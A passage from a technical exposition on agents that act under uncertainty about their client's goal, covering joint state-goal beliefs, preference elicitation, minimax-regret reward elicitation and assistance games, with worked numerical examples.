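They also prove that such an agent's regret grows only with the logarithm of time when the list of candidates is finite. Regret is the agent's total shortfall against an agent that knew the right parameter. The proof assumes that any two candidates predict noticeably different observations after every history. The tiger agent's two candidate goals fail this condition when it can only listen, because they predict exactly the same sounds.

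The enlarged problem is harder to solve because the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of goals. A goal made up of ten yes-or-no preferences has 1,024 possible values.

### When no evidence about the goal can arrive

If the agent will never learn more about the goal, it can plan with the average of the candidate reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proved this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for an agent that has inferred a distribution over reward functions from an expert's behaviour. They assume that the agent sees the state and knows the transition probabilities, that the reward depends only on the state, and that the distribution is fixed.

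The proof takes a few lines. Write the rewards of all the states as a vector $R$, and let $T^\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under a policy $\pi$. The policy's values satisfy $V^\pi=R+\gamma T^\pi V^\pi$, so

$$V^\pi=(I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}R .$$

The matrix on the right depends on the policy but not on the rewards, so each value is a weighted sum of rewards with fixed weights. Taking the expectation over the possible reward functions gives

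$$\mathbb E[V^\pi]=(I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}\,\mathbb E[R],$$

which is exactly the value of $\pi$ when the reward function is $\mathbb E[R]$. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward function therefore has the highest expected value from every starting state.

Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem in terms of loss, the gap between the policy's values and the best achievable values for the true reward function. They claim that the mean-reward policy minimises the expected loss however one combines the losses for different starting states, including by taking the length of the vector they form. This is true for a sum or weighted average, but not for the vector's length. Suppose two goals are equally likely and there are two starting states. In state 1, action $a$ loses 2 under the first goal and nothing under the second, while $b$ loses nothing under the first and 2.2 under the second.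 State 2 has the same losses with the goals swapped. The mean reward favours $a$ in both states, which gives a loss vector of length 2 under either goal. Switching to $b$ in state 1 gives a length of zero under the first goal and 2.97 under the second, an average of about 1.49. This doesn't matter for an agent that maximises expected return, as the agents here do.

The result extends to hidden states if the state and the goal start out independent, and if neither the transitions nor the observations depend on the goal. The agent's belief about the goal then never moves from its starting distribution $\mu(\theta)$, and the joint belief is always $b(s)\mu(\theta)$. The expected immediate reward becomes

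$$\rho(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,\bar R(s,a),\qquad \bar R(s,a)=\sum_\theta \mu(\theta)R(s,a;\theta).$$

This is a POMDP with the known reward function $\bar R$, and a belief about the world state is again enough. The goal must be independent of the tiger's location for this to work. If instead the tiger is on the left exactly when the client is the zookeeper, $\bar R$ is −45 for either door in either state, even though opening the left door always earns 10.

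Suppose the agent is 95% sure that it works for a treasure hunter and has no way to find out more. Averaging the two reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, gives 4.5 for opening the door away from the tiger and −94.5 for opening the tiger's door. The agent should solve the ordinary tiger problem with these numbers. After two sounds from the left, it expects a reward of about 1.5 from opening the right-hand door, compared with 6.7 if it were certain that it worked for the treasure hunter.

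Acting on the most likely goal can be much worse than following the mean-reward policy. If the agent knows where the tiger is and assigns a 60% probability to the client being the zookeeper, opening the tiger's door has an expected reward of −34. The mean-reward policy keeps listening, even though a client of either type would want the agent to open a door at once, so a policy can be best on average without being best for any of the possible goals.

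The agent averages the reward function, not the goal parameter $\theta$. If a client is equally likely to want a room at 16 or 24 degrees, and any other temperature is useless to them, the mean of $\theta$ is 20, a temperature that is certain to be useless. The mean reward function gives 16 and 24 degrees half the full reward each. The two kinds of averaging agree when the reward is linear in $\theta$, as in the example where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the theorem to a robot that has finished learning from a person and must act alone.

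### What an answer is worth

We now give the agent a fourth action, asking the client what they want. The answer is correct with probability 0.9, whichever goal the client has, and asking has a reward of −1. The theory doesn't have to change, because asking is an action whose observation depends on $\theta$. The client's behaviour, such as turning up with a cage, could also be evidence of their goal.

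Suppose first that the agent knows the tiger is on the left. If the client answers "the tiger", $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and opening the left door has an expected reward of $110\times0.9-100=-1$. If a second answer agrees with the first, $q$ rises to $0.81/0.82\approx0.988$, and the expected reward rises to about 8.7. If the answers disagree, $q$ returns to 0.5. These expected rewards don't include the penalty for asking.

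The value of information is the gain in expected reward from learning something before choosing. Like a single sound in the original problem, a single answer has no value to an agent with one decision left, because its best expected reward is −1 with or without the answer. Two answers agree with probability 0.82, so hearing both raises the expected reward to $0.82\times8.66-0.18\times1$, about 6.9. This is a gain of 7.9, the most the agent should give up for the pair. An agent that judged each question only by how much the answer would improve its next decision would never begin asking. The Bellman equation for the joint belief avoids this mistake because it includes the value of later questions.

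With many steps available, the agent can keep asking about the goal until one answer leads by two. This takes 2.4 questions on average and gives an expected reward of 6.2 after subtracting the penalties for asking. Waiting for a lead of three takes 3.7 questions and gives 6.1, so it is slightly too cautious for one opening. But the client's goal doesn't change between rounds, so the answers remain useful for as long as the client stays, whereas a sound is useful only until the tiger moves. If there are two rounds and the agent can see the tiger in both, a lead of three is better, with an expected total reward of 16.0 against 14.9.

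When the agent is unsure both where the tiger is and what the client wants, evidence about one helps it choose a door only if it also has evidence about the other. The table below gives the expected reward for opening the better door, before subtracting the penalties for listening and asking, when the agent starts with 50% beliefs about each and treats the two as independent.

| | No answer | One answer | Two agreeing answers |
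|---|---|---|---|
| **No sounds** | −45 | −45 | −45 |
| **Two sounds from the same side** | −45 | −3.7 | 5.4 |
| **Tiger's position known** | −45 | −1 | 8.7 |

The top row and the left-hand column never improve. An agent that learned everything about the world but nothing about its client's goal would be no better able to choose a door than when it started.

Reward signals can also be evidence about the goal. Suppose the agent opens the left door at $p=q=0.5$, can't see what comes out, and learns that it earned −100. Either the client was a treasure hunter and met a tiger, or the client was a zookeeper and found gold. These are equally likely, so $q$ is still 0.5. If the agent had been 97% sure that the tiger was on the left, the same signal would have made it 97% sure that the client was a treasure hunter. How much the agent learns about the goal from a reward depends on how much it knows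 about the rest of the state.

Garrido-Merchán works through an example that isolates the value of seeing rewards. An agent has three pulls on two slot machines. One is known to pay 1 with probability 0.5, and the other pays 1 with an unknown probability for which the agent has a uniform prior. If the agent could not see its winnings, the mean-reward result would apply, both machines would have a mean of 0.5, and every plan would be worth 1.5. If it can see them, it should try the unknown machine first. After a win, that machine's mean rises to two thirds and the agent stays with it. After a loss, the mean falls to one third and the agent switches. This plan is worth 1.667, so seeing the rewards is worth one sixth.

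### Bayes-adaptive models and Harsanyi's types

Michael Duff developed the same construction in 2002 for an agent that doesn't know how its environment works. In his Bayes-adaptive MDP, the state consists of the visible physical state and the agent's distribution over the unknown transition probabilities. An optimal policy for this enlarged process makes the best trade-off, given the prior, between learning about the environment and collecting reward. Stéphane Ross and colleagues extended the model to hidden states in 2007 with the Bayes-adaptive POMDP, in which the agent keeps a joint belief about the physical state and the unknown probabilities. The reward function is usually known in both models.

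Whether $\theta$ sits in the transition function or the reward function makes little difference mathematically, but it matters a good deal in practice. An agent that can see the state gets evidence about the transition probabilities every time it acts, so opening a door teaches it something about how the door opens. It learns whether it should have opened the door only if the environment responds differently depending on the goal, and a designer may have to build in that response.

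John Harsanyi had already used this device in game theory in 1967, to turn games in which players don't know each other's payoffs into games with known rules and a hidden random draw. He gave each player a type, which fixes what that player wants and knows, and added an opening move in which chance draws everyone's type from a prior that all the players share. Each player sees only their own type.

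Garrido-Merchán gives an example of a firm about to face a new competitor. Fighting earns the firm −1 if the competitor is strong and 2 if it is weak, while accommodating earns 1 in either case. Suppose both types enter the market. If the firm's prior probability that the competitor is strong is 0.6, fighting has an expected payoff of 0.2, so the firm should accommodate. With the same payoffs but a prior below one third, it should fight.

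With a single player who can't see their own type, Harsanyi's construction is the same as adding $\theta$ to the hidden state. Garrido-Merchán calls this a matter of definition, not a theorem, with the small difference that Duff's unknown is a whole set of transition probabilities rather than one item from a finite list. In games, a player may also give up some payoff to hide their type, which has no equivalent for a lone agent. The client in the tiger problem is part of the environment and answers with fixed probabilities, so there is no need to explain why they would answer truthfully.

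### Rewards that exist but are only sometimes visible

Recent work studies agents that cannot always observe their rewards. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, but the spill is just as undesirable.

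Their model has two parts, an environment and a monitor, each with its own states, actions and rewards. The monitor determines what the agent sees of the environment's rewards. At each step the environment generates a reward $r^e$, and the agent receives a proxy for it that may be accurate, distorted or missing. The monitor can also penalise the agent for using it, through a reward $r^m$. The agent should maximise the discounted sum of $r^e+r^m$, including the $r^e$ it never saw. In earlier work on active reinforcement learning, an agent could always see a reward by accepting a penalty. Here it may first have to find a working sensor or wait until the owner gets home.

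Parisi and colleagues tested several ways to handle missing rewards in a grid of nine cells, where the goal was worth 1, penalty cells were worth −10 and each monitored step subtracted 0.2. An agent that counted missing rewards as zero learned to walk through the penalty cells unmonitored. One that discarded every step with a missing reward learned to ask for monitoring all the time. The best agent estimated the reward of each cell and action from monitored steps and used that estimate on unmonitored ones. It is guaranteed to find an optimal policy eventually if it can keep reaching every situation, and if the monitor eventually shows the reward for every state and action and never shows a false one.

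Finding those rewards takes deliberate effort. A common way to make a learning agent explore is to have it assume that anything untried is excellent, so that it tries everything and corrects its estimates from the results. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) shows how this fails in an example with a small coin nearby, a large coin further away, and a button that the agent must press before it can see what a coin is worth. The agent assumes that both coins are equally excellent and takes the nearer one. It can't see the reward, so it has no reason to revise that assumption. To learn what the coins are worth, it would have to press the button first, although pressing it earns nothing.

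Some rewards may stay invisible whatever the agent does. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling (2025) design an agent that is optimistic about rewards it can still hope to see and pessimistic about those it can't. They prove that it converges to a minimax-optimal policy, one with the best worst-case guarantee, and give the first bound on how much experience it needs. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) move from small tables of states to function approximation, which lets an agent apply what it learned in monitored states to similar unmonitored ones. Because the agent can overgeneralize, they also propose a more cautious way of choosing policies that accounts for its uncertainty about rewards.

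Mohammedalamen and Bowling distinguish these problems from POMDPs because a POMDP hides the state while a monitored MDP hides the reward. The distinction is useful for designing algorithms, but the augmented state covers both cases if $\theta$ is the environment's reward function, the agent sees the physical state, and the monitor determines when an observation depends on $\theta$. The monitored-MDP algorithms have no prior, and this changes what they recommend. If the rewards are never visible, Mohammedalamen and Bowling call the problem hopeless, but Ramachandran and Amir solved this case for an agent with a prior. A tiger agent that knows where the tiger is and is 95% sure of its client can expect 4.5 from opening a door, whereas an agent that plans for the worst client on the list will never open one.

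### What the joint belief takes for granted

The modeller has to list the possible goals before the agent starts. Suppose the client is a building inspector who wants both doors left shut. An agent that gives this goal a probability of zero will still give it zero after any amount of evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence. If the inspector answers "neither" and that answer has probability zero under both listed goals, the denominator in the update is zero and the agent's new belief is undefined.

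The agent also needs a prior over the list of possible goals. A poor prior usually matters less as evidence accumulates, but without evidence nothing corrects it, and the agent's decision depends entirely on it. For example, when the tiger's position is known, opening the door that suits one goal has an expected reward of −45 if the prior gives that goal a probability of 50%, and 4.5 if the probability is 95%.

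The candidate reward functions must share a unit. If we multiply all of the zookeeper's rewards by ten, the wanted door is worth 100 and the other −1,000. An agent that knows it works for a zookeeper will behave as before, since the unit of a single reward function is a convention. But the agent that is 95% sure it works for a treasure hunter now expects $0.95\times10-0.05\times1000=-40.5$ from opening the treasure door, instead of 4.5. The choices either client makes for themselves would not show which scale is right.

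The agent also assumes a link between the goal and the evidence, which in the tiger problem is that clients' answers are correct 90% of the time. If clients actually answer at random, two agreeing answers still raise the agent's belief to 0.988. It then opens a door expecting a reward of 8.7 when the true expected reward is −45, and more answers would make it more confident without making it more accurate.

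Finally, the factor $\mathbf 1[\theta'=\theta]$ keeps the goal fixed. A modeller who knew that the client changes with probability 0.1 between rounds could put that into the transition function. The agent's belief after two agreeing answers would then fall from 0.988 to 0.89 by the next round, low enough that it should ask again. The sufficiency theorem still applies as long as the modeller has decided to judge each door by the goal of whoever is the client when it opens. If one client changes their mind, especially because of the agent's own actions, someone has to decide whether the old goal or the new one should count, and the joint belief contains no information about that.

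## An adviser that must ask for preferences: where the prior and the units come from

The agent in the tiger problem started with a prior over its client's goals, and the modeller had put the rewards for every goal on the same scale. A program that advises real people needs a source for both the prior and the common scale. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, studied the choice of a prenatal test. The tests can detect a chromosomal abnormality but carry a risk of miscarriage, and women differ in how they weigh the benefit against the risk. Clinicians often applied a single utility function to all patients, and so recommended testing to every woman over 35. Chajewska and colleagues wanted a program that would question each woman and make a recommendation based on her preferences.

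### Choosing the next question

A person's utilities are usually measured with the standard gamble. The adviser sets the utility of the best outcome at 1 and that of the worst at 0. It then asks the client to choose between another outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. The client's utility for that outcome is the $p$ at which they are indifferent between the two. Finding this point takes a series of questions for each outcome, and people's answers are least reliable close to it. The prenatal model has 108 outcomes, so a full interview would be far too long.

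Chajewska and colleagues avoid the full interview by starting from a prior over utility functions, which they estimate from the utilities of other women. Each answer shows only whether one utility is above or below one value of $p$. The program updates its distribution by Bayes' rule, then asks whichever question is now worth most, often about a different outcome. At any point, its best recommendation is the strategy optimal for the mean utilities, just as the tiger agent planned with the mean reward function.

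Suppose a travel adviser can book a client either a mountain trip or a seaside trip. It knows that the client's utility for the mountains is 0.6, and it has a uniform prior from 0 to 1 for the seaside. If it asks nothing it should book the mountains, since the mean for the seaside is 0.5. Now suppose it asks whether the client would prefer the seaside to a gamble with $p=0.6$. With probability 0.4 the answer is yes, and the mean for the seaside rises to 0.8. Otherwise the adviser books the mountains as before. The expected utility after the question is

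$$0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.6=0.68,$$

so the question is worth 0.08. A gamble with $p=0.5$ would split the adviser's uncertainty in half but be worth only 0.075, and one with $p=0.2$ would be worth nothing, because even a yes would only bring the seaside level with the mountains.

The best question is at 0.6 because the two trips tie there. Chajewska and colleagues prove that if the prior treats the utilities of different outcomes as independent, the most valuable gamble for any outcome is at a point where two strategies tie. The program therefore has only a short list of gambles to compare. The travel adviser can stop after one answer because the answer shows which trip the client prefers, although the utility of the seaside may still be anywhere between 0.6 and 1. In general, the program stops when the expected loss from its current recommendation, compared with the best strategy for the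 client's true utilities, falls below a chosen threshold.

Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on the recorded utility functions of 51 pregnant women, each time estimating the prior from four fifths of them and using the rest for the test. They repeated this for every possible age of the mother, so the results below are given as ranges.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
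| **Average number of questions** | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| **Largest number of questions** | 16 | 16 |
| **Average utility lost** | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| **Largest utility lost** | 0.28 | 0.087 |

These are very few questions for 108 outcomes. But the stopping rule limits only the average loss the program expects under its prior, so a woman with unusual preferences can still get bad advice. A loss of 0.28 is more than a quarter of the distance between the worst and best outcomes. The prior was also crude. With so few women, the researchers had to treat the utilities as independent of each other and of the woman's age.

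### Elicitation as a POMDP

The program looks only one question ahead. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, instead plans the whole interview by treating the client's utility function as the hidden state. For $n$ outcomes, the utility function is a list $u$ of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1.

| Part of the POMDP | In an interview |
|---|---|
| **Hidden state** | The client's utility function $u$, which never changes |
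| **Actions** | Ask about a gamble, or make a final decision $d$ |
| **Observations** | Yes or no, with a fixed chance of error |
| **Reward** | $-c$ for a question; $\sum_s \Pr_d(s)\,u(s)$ for a decision, where $\Pr_d(s)$ is the chance that $d$ leads to outcome $s$ |
| **End** | The process stops after a decision |

No separate stopping threshold is necessary. If $P$ is the adviser's belief about $u$ and $P_r$ is its belief after answer $r$, the Bellman equation is

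$$V^*(P)=\max\Big\{\max_d \mathbb E_P\big[EU(d,u)\big],\ \max_q\Big[-c+\gamma\sum_r\Pr(r\mid q,P)\,V^*(P_r)\Big]\Big\},$$

where $EU(d,u)$ is the reward for decision $d$ in the table. The adviser stops asking when the first term is at least as large as the second.

In the tiger problem, a single answer had no value, but two together did. Boutilier constructs an interview with the same property. There are seven outcomes, and the first six form a ring. The client has a utility of about 0.95 for two neighbouring outcomes in the ring and about 0.05 for the other four. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one the client prefers. The seventh outcome has a utility of about 0.75. The adviser can choose either the seventh outcome for certain or a lottery that gives an even chance of each outcome in a neighbouring pair.

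Without questions, a pair has an expected utility of 0.35, so the adviser should take the safe outcome, which has a utility of 0.75. If the adviser learns that the client likes outcome 6, two pairs remain, and choosing either has an expected utility of $(0.95+0.5)/2=0.725$, still below that of the safe outcome. No single answer can change the decision, so an adviser using the method of Chajewska and colleagues would ask nothing. But two or three correct answers always identify the pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95. Boutilier subtracts 0.02 from the utility for each question, or about 0.05 for the whole interview.

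The value function is difficult to compute because the hidden state is continuous, which makes the belief a probability density rather than a short list of numbers. Boutilier therefore has to approximate the function. For a problem with four outcomes, the main part of this took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time, and choosing each question then took a few hundredths of a second. Boutilier admits that the approximate adviser often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. In the seven-outcome problem, it sometimes kept asking about one outcome when it already had enough information to make the best decision. The formulation is exact, but these experiments don't show that it produced better interviews than the simpler method on realistic problems.

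### Clients who don't know their own utilities

Both programs assume the client has a utility function and can report on it, if imperfectly. In the 1970s, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot proposed a theory of "adaptive utility" for people who are uncertain about their own preferences and learn them from experience. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) illustrates the theory with a person buying lunch who has often eaten apples but never tried a banana.

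Suppose an apple is worth 0.6 to this person, and a banana will turn out to be worth either 1 or 0, with equal probability. For a single lunch, the apple is better, because the banana's expected utility is 0.5. An adaptive utility function averages over possible preferences in this way, so for one decision the theory agrees with ordinary expected utility. For two lunches, eating apples is worth 1.2. Trying the banana first and then eating whichever fruit is better is worth 0.5 on the first day and $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.6=0.8$ on the second, a total of 1.3. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe such early exploration as an investment whose return is information.

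Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Houlding describes Erdem and Keane's study of three years of detergent purchases in the United States. A model in which shoppers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they maximise the utility of each purchase.

A client who has never eaten a banana can answer a standard gamble about bananas only from expectation, not experience. In Boutilier's model, wrong answers come from random error around the true utility, so asking again helps. But asking this client again would only produce the same expectation, and the adviser would do better to recommend trying a banana. Other clients have no preference about an outcome until the conversation leads them to form one. Chajewska and colleagues acknowledge that the utilities a standard gamble yields also depend on the order in which the interviewer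 varies $p$.

In adaptive utility, a person's preferences stay fixed while their beliefs about those preferences change. Cyert and DeGroot thought the theory could explain fads. Houlding disagrees, because a fad is more likely to come from a change in people's actual preferences.

### Comparing the units of two goals

Even an adviser with a good prior needs a way to compare utilities between goals. Suppose a client has one of two goals, A or B, and the probability of A is 0.6. Under goal A, outcome $x$ has value 1 and outcome $y$ has value 0, and under goal B these values are reversed. The expected value of $x$ is 0.6 and that of $y$ is 0.4, so the adviser should recommend $x$.

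Doubling B's numbers makes $y$ worth 2 and leaves $x$ worth 0. A client with goal B would still make the same choices, but the expected value of $y$ is now 0.8, so the adviser should recommend $y$.

In general, if we multiply the utilities for each goal $\theta$ by a positive number $\alpha_\theta$, the adviser chooses the decision $d$ that maximises

$$\sum_\theta \Pr(\theta)\,\alpha_\theta\,u_\theta(d).$$

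Only the product $\Pr(\theta)\,\alpha_\theta$ affects the choice. If the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of A, doubling B's unit has the same effect on the recommendation as changing the odds to 4 to 3 against A. Adding a constant to all of B's utilities still has no effect. The adviser therefore needs to compare the goals' units but not their zero points, and no single utility function supplies that comparison of units.

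The units also affect how many questions the adviser should ask. With the original numbers, learning the client's goal raises the expected value from 0.6 to 1, a gain of 0.4. With B's numbers doubled, it raises the expected value from 0.8 to 1.4, a gain of 0.6. If asking always subtracts 0.5 from the value, whatever the goal is, the adviser should ask only in the second case.

Boutilier acknowledged the problem in a footnote to his POMDP paper and suggested that worried readers think of utility as money. Boutilier (2003) then examined when the axioms of decision theory justify averaging over utility functions. According to Houlding, his solution requires all possible utility functions to share the same best and worst outcomes, and gives each of those two outcomes the same value in every function. The 0-to-1 scale in the prenatal and seven-outcome problems works the same way.

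When the goals share anchors, standard gambles can show how much the choice between two outcomes matters under each goal. Suppose the utilities of $x$ and $y$ are 0.8 and 0.7 under goal A, and 0.3 and 0.9 under goal B. A client with goal A would accept only a small extra risk of the worst outcome to get $x$ instead of $y$, while a client with goal B would accept a large extra risk to get $y$ instead of $x$. If goal A has probability 0.6, the expected utilities are 0.60 for $x$ and 0.78 for $y$, so the adviser should recommend $y$ even though A is more likely.

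Houlding objects that the best outcome often differs between possible goals, as when the client may prefer either apples or bananas. Even when the best outcome is the same, a client with goal B might care twice as much about everything, including the difference between the best outcome and the worst, and no choice between gambles would reveal it. Giving the anchors the same values under every goal rules this out by assumption. Money has a similar weakness as an anchor, since a hundred pounds may matter much less to a client with one set of tastes than to the same client with another.

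Houlding's own proposal, which doesn't need a shared best outcome, has the client rank pairs of an outcome and a set of preferences, such as eating a banana as someone who loves bananas. The best pair gets a value of 1, the worst gets 0, and the client values every other pair by comparing it with gambles between those two. This produces a common unit, but the client must say whether they would rather have a banana as a banana lover or an apple as an apple lover. Nobody can offer a person that choice, and Houlding concedes that the task is "far from trivial" and may be impossible when there are many possible preferences.

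Another answer comes from the philosophy of moral uncertainty, which studies how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord have defended variance normalisation, which rescales each theory's values so that their variance across the options is the same. This gives each theory equal influence before it is weighted by its probability. In the example with $x$ and $y$, the rescaling removes the effect of doubling B's numbers. Both goals get a gap of 2 between their two outcomes, and $x$ wins by $0.6\times2$ to $0.4\times2$.

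One objection is that the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose we add a third option $z$, worth −1 under goal A and 0 under goal B. The adviser would not recommend $z$, because it is never better than $x$ or $y$ under either goal. But $z$ spreads out A's values, and after rescaling, the gap between $x$ and $y$ is about 1.22 under A and 2.12 under B. Weighted by probability, the gaps are 0.73 in favour of $x$ and 0.85 in favour of $y$, so the recommendation changes to $y$. Using the variance over all conceivable options would avoid this, but then someone has to decide how much weight each option gets. The other objection is that some goals may have less at stake. If a client with goal A hardly cares whether they get $x$ or $y$, variance normalisation counts that slight preference as much as a strong one.

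The anchoring methods are meant to estimate how much is at stake under each goal, whereas variance normalisation applies a fairness rule instead. That rule makes sense for moral theories that offer no common measure. For a single client, it seems better to ask what they would give up under each goal, and to treat the exchange rate between goals as an assumption that the modeller should state and vary.

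### Planning with bounds instead of a prior

An adviser may have no data to build a prior from. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, consider a planner that knows the transition probabilities of an MDP but has only upper and lower bounds on the reward for each state and action. They adapt a method that Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) used for single decisions in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*.

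Let $f(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. The policy's value under a reward function $r$ is then $r\cdot f=\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)f(s,a)$. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that reward function:

$$R(f,r)=\max_g\,(r\cdot g)-r\cdot f .$$

The maximum regret of a policy $f$ is the largest value of $R(f,r)$ over all reward functions $r$ within the bounds. The planner chooses the policy whose maximum regret is smallest.

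Suppose a planner knows that one policy is worth between 2 and 10 and a second is worth between 3 and 4. The first policy's regret is at most 2, which occurs when it is worth 2 and the second is worth 4. The second policy's regret is at most 7, which occurs when it is worth 3 and the first is worth 10. Minimising maximum regret therefore selects the first policy. Maximin, the more common worst-case rule, compares only the lowest possible value of each policy. It selects the second, because 3 is more than 2, which means forgoing a possible gain of 7 to avoid a possible loss of 2.

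Unlike an agent with a prior, the planner can do better still by randomising. If it follows the first policy with probability 7/9, its maximum regret falls to about 1.6, because the two policies do badly under different reward functions.

Questions reduce the maximum regret by tightening the bounds. If the planner asks whether the first policy is worth at least 6 and the answer is yes, the maximum regret falls to zero, although the policy's value may still be anywhere from 6 to 10. Regan and Boutilier ask such questions about the rewards for single states and actions, always at the midpoint between the current bounds. To choose which reward to ask about, they multiply the width of each reward's interval by how often its action is taken in its state by the current policy, or by the rival policy that causes it the most regret.

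The experiment used 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, each with 50 unknown rewards. On average, the planner reached a maximum regret of zero in fewer than 100 questions, and its policy was close to optimal after 50. At the end, the reward intervals still had about 68% of their original total width. Always asking about the widest interval reduced the total width to about 16%, but regret fell more slowly because many of the questions concerned rewards that didn't affect the choice of policy.

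In a larger problem, the planner had to divide computing resources between two servers. The problem had 900 combinations of state and action, and regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered roughly 12% of them. With maximin policies, the same method of choosing questions covered 68% of the combinations and produced worse policies.

This method has several drawbacks, the first of which is computation. An ordinary MDP planner can work backwards one step at a time, but doing that with regret would let the reward function change between steps, producing a policy that protects against combinations that can't occur. Regan and Boutilier instead solve an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, which is practical only for small MDPs. A faster approximation took under three seconds per calculation on the server problem.

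A planner that ignores probabilities also gives up expected reward when those probabilities are known. Suppose the first policy in the example is worth 2 with probability 0.95 and 10 with probability 0.05, while the second is worth 3.5 on average. The first has an expected value of only 2.4, but a planner that must pick one of the two and uses only the bounds will pick it. In return, the planner is guaranteed that no other policy can be better than its choice by more than the maximum regret, whatever the true rewards are.

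An adviser without a prior still needs a common unit. In the example with goals A and B, recommending $x$ and recommending $y$ each have a maximum regret of 1. Doubling B's numbers raises the maximum regret of $x$ to 2 and leaves that of $y$ at 1, so the adviser again recommends $y$. Regan and Boutilier can compare regrets because their questions put all the rewards on one scale, and they suggest asking those questions as standard gambles.

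The experiments also assumed that every answer was correct. If a client wrongly says that a reward is at least 6 when it is 5, the true reward function falls outside the bounds, and later questions about that reward cannot bring it back inside them. Boutilier's earlier POMDP adviser allowed for a 3% error rate and could revise its estimates. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

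## Paperclips or staples: learning the goal from a person who knows it

The advisers in the previous section learned about their clients only by asking questions. Many people who need help are also working on the task themselves, and their actions are evidence of what they want. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) modelled this situation as a hidden-goal MDP in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. A person and an assistant take turns acting in a world that both can see. The person has one goal from a finite set, and that goal stays the same until the task ends. The assistant sees the person's actions but not the goal, and its objective is to maximise the person's reward.

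The model includes a fixed policy $\pi(a\mid s,g)$ for the person, which gives the probability that they take action $a$ in state $s$ when their goal is $g$. This policy doesn't have to be good. Suppose someone looking for a tax form opens the "Finance" folder first with probability 0.9, and someone looking for holiday photos does so with probability 0.1. If the two goals are equally likely initially, an assistant that sees the person open "Finance" first should believe with probability 0.9 that they want the tax form. The person is part of the environment, like the client in the tiger problem, so the assistant faces a POMDP whose hidden states are pairs of world state and goal.

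Fern and colleagues prove that this POMDP is hard to solve, even though the only hidden part is a goal that never changes. Deciding whether the assistant can reach a given expected reward in a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if the world itself has no randomness. For general POMDPs without randomness, the same question is only NP-complete. Hidden-goal MDPs are harder because the person's policy can be random even when the world isn't. The proof uses a person who acts at random and reveals nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

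Real users are usually more informative, so Fern and colleagues also studied a restricted version. The person is competent, can ignore unhelpful suggestions, and gets a bonus of 1 each time they take a suggested action they consider good. An assistant that considers only the next bonus then does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. Its expected shortfall is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, so with 1,024 equally likely folders it earns at most ten fewer bonuses on average.

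### A game with two decision-makers

A model that gives the person a fixed policy leaves out teaching. Someone training a new colleague often works more slowly than usual, or adds an unnecessary step, so that the colleague can learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the person a second decision-maker. They called their model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, after inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming the behaviour is close to optimal. Later authors usually call the model an assistance game.

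An assistance game has a set of world states $S$, a set of actions $A_H$ for the human and a set $A_R$ for the robot. The transition function $T(s'\mid s,a_H,a_R)$ depends on both players' actions. The game also has a set $\Theta$ of goal parameters, a reward function $R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta)$, a discount factor, and a starting distribution $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ that both players know. At the start, $s_0$ and $\theta$ are drawn from $P_0$, and only the human sees $\theta$. At each step, both players see the world state, choose their actions and then see what the other did.

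The same reward function scores both players, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without the designer rewarding either activity. The robot also doesn't take on the person's desires as its own. If it learns that the person wants coffee, it should bring them coffee and not want any for itself.

A solution is a pair of policies with the highest possible expected return. In general, finding the best joint plan for two agents who see different things is much harder than solving a POMDP, because each agent has to consider everything the other might have seen. The problem is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that assistance games avoid this difficulty. They show that every assistance game has a corresponding POMDP with $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ hidden states, in which a single decision-maker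 can match the expected return of any pair of policies (Theorem 1). They also show that there is an optimal pair in which the robot's policy depends only on the world state and its belief about $\theta$, and the person's policy depends only on these and $\theta$ itself (Corollary 1).

### The coordinator

The single decision-maker in Theorem 1 is an imaginary coordinator who sees the world states and both players' actions but not $\theta$. The coordinator tells the robot which action to take. It gives the person a decision rule $\delta:\Theta\to A_H$ instead of a specific action, because the right action depends on $\theta$. The rule might be "make staples if $\theta$ is below one half, and paperclips otherwise". The person applies the rule to the true $\theta$ and acts. The coordinator sees the action, rules out every value of $\theta$ for which the rule would have given a different action,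 and issues its next pair of instructions.

The coordinator's problem is a POMDP with a known reward function. Its hidden state is $(s,\theta)$, each of its actions is a pair $(\delta,a_R)$, and its observations are the person's actions and the visible world state. By the sufficiency theorem, the coordinator needs only the world state and its belief about $\theta$ to act optimally.

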